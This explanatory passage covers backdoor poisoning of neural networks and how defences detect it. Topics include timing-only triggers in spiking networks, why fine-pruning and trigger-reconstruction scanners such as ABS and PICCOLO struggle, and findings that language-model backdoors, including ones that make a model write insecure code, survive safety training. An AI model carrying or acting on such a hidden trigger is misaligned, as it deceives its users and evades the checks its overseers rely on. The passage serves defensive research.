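Neurons in a spiking neural network send short pulses instead of continuous numbers. Each neuron adds its input to a stored value that decays over time, and it fires when that value reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and the stored value halves at each step, two inputs of 0.6 that arrive together make 1.2, so the neuron fires. If the second input arrives one step later, the total is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, so the neuron does not fire.

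*Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026) uses this sensitivity to build a trigger for recordings from cameras that register changes in brightness. The trigger changes only the timing of events in a recording and keeps the number of events at each pixel the same. In five of the six combinations of dataset and network, at least one version of the trigger worked every time. A clean network almost never gave the target label when the same timing changes were applied, so the response came from the poisoned training.

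Defences that add up the events over time before inspecting them cannot detect this trigger. Fine-pruning avoids this weakness because it never looks for the trigger, and it can work if the backdoor relies on neurons that fire only during an unusual burst. However, fine-pruning ranks neurons by their average activation, which also hides timing. These recordings have 16 steps, so a neuron that fires once per recording averages only about 0.06, even if correct classification depends on that pulse.

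### Triggers made of words

Text creates a different difficulty for ABS, because words can't be changed in small steps as pixel values can. An attacker can't type anything halfway between "tiger" and "teapot". Trying every combination isn't feasible either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token triggers.

One solution is to search over mixtures of words. The model represents each word $w$ by a vector $e_w$, so the scanner can feed it a weighted average:

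$$e = \sum_w p_w e_w, \qquad p_w \ge 0, \qquad \sum_w p_w = 1$$

The weights $p_w$ can change gradually, so gradient descent works again. *PICCOLO*, a text scanner that Yingqi Liu and colleagues published in 2022, uses this approach. It converts the model into an equivalent form that is differentiable over distributions of words, then searches for a distribution that produces the target label. Like ABS, it tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model itself.

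The best mixture may not correspond to any real word, though. Suppose two words have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model computes $1 - |x - y|$ from the two coordinates, which it can do with two ReLU neurons. Each word gives 0, but an equal mixture gives 1. The search would settle on an input that no user could enter. PICCOLO therefore treats the distribution as a list of likely trigger words and tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to them.

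Models that write text also lack a fixed set of classes. ABS looks for a neuron that raises one class above all others. A language model chooses between tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and it would not be surprising if an ordinary neuron favoured one of them. The attacker's target may also be a whole sentence or a kind of behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which no single logit represents.

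Fine-pruning does not need to reconstruct the trigger, so it avoids the problem of discrete triggers, but it relies on further training to weaken whatever pruning leaves behind. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors in language models could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Yang and colleagues found similar persistence in their 2026 tests on LLaVA, where fine-tuning on clean examples left attack success above 80% in 11 of 12 cases. In those tests the language model was frozen and the backdoor was in the adapter, so they are only indirect evidence about backdoors inside a language model.
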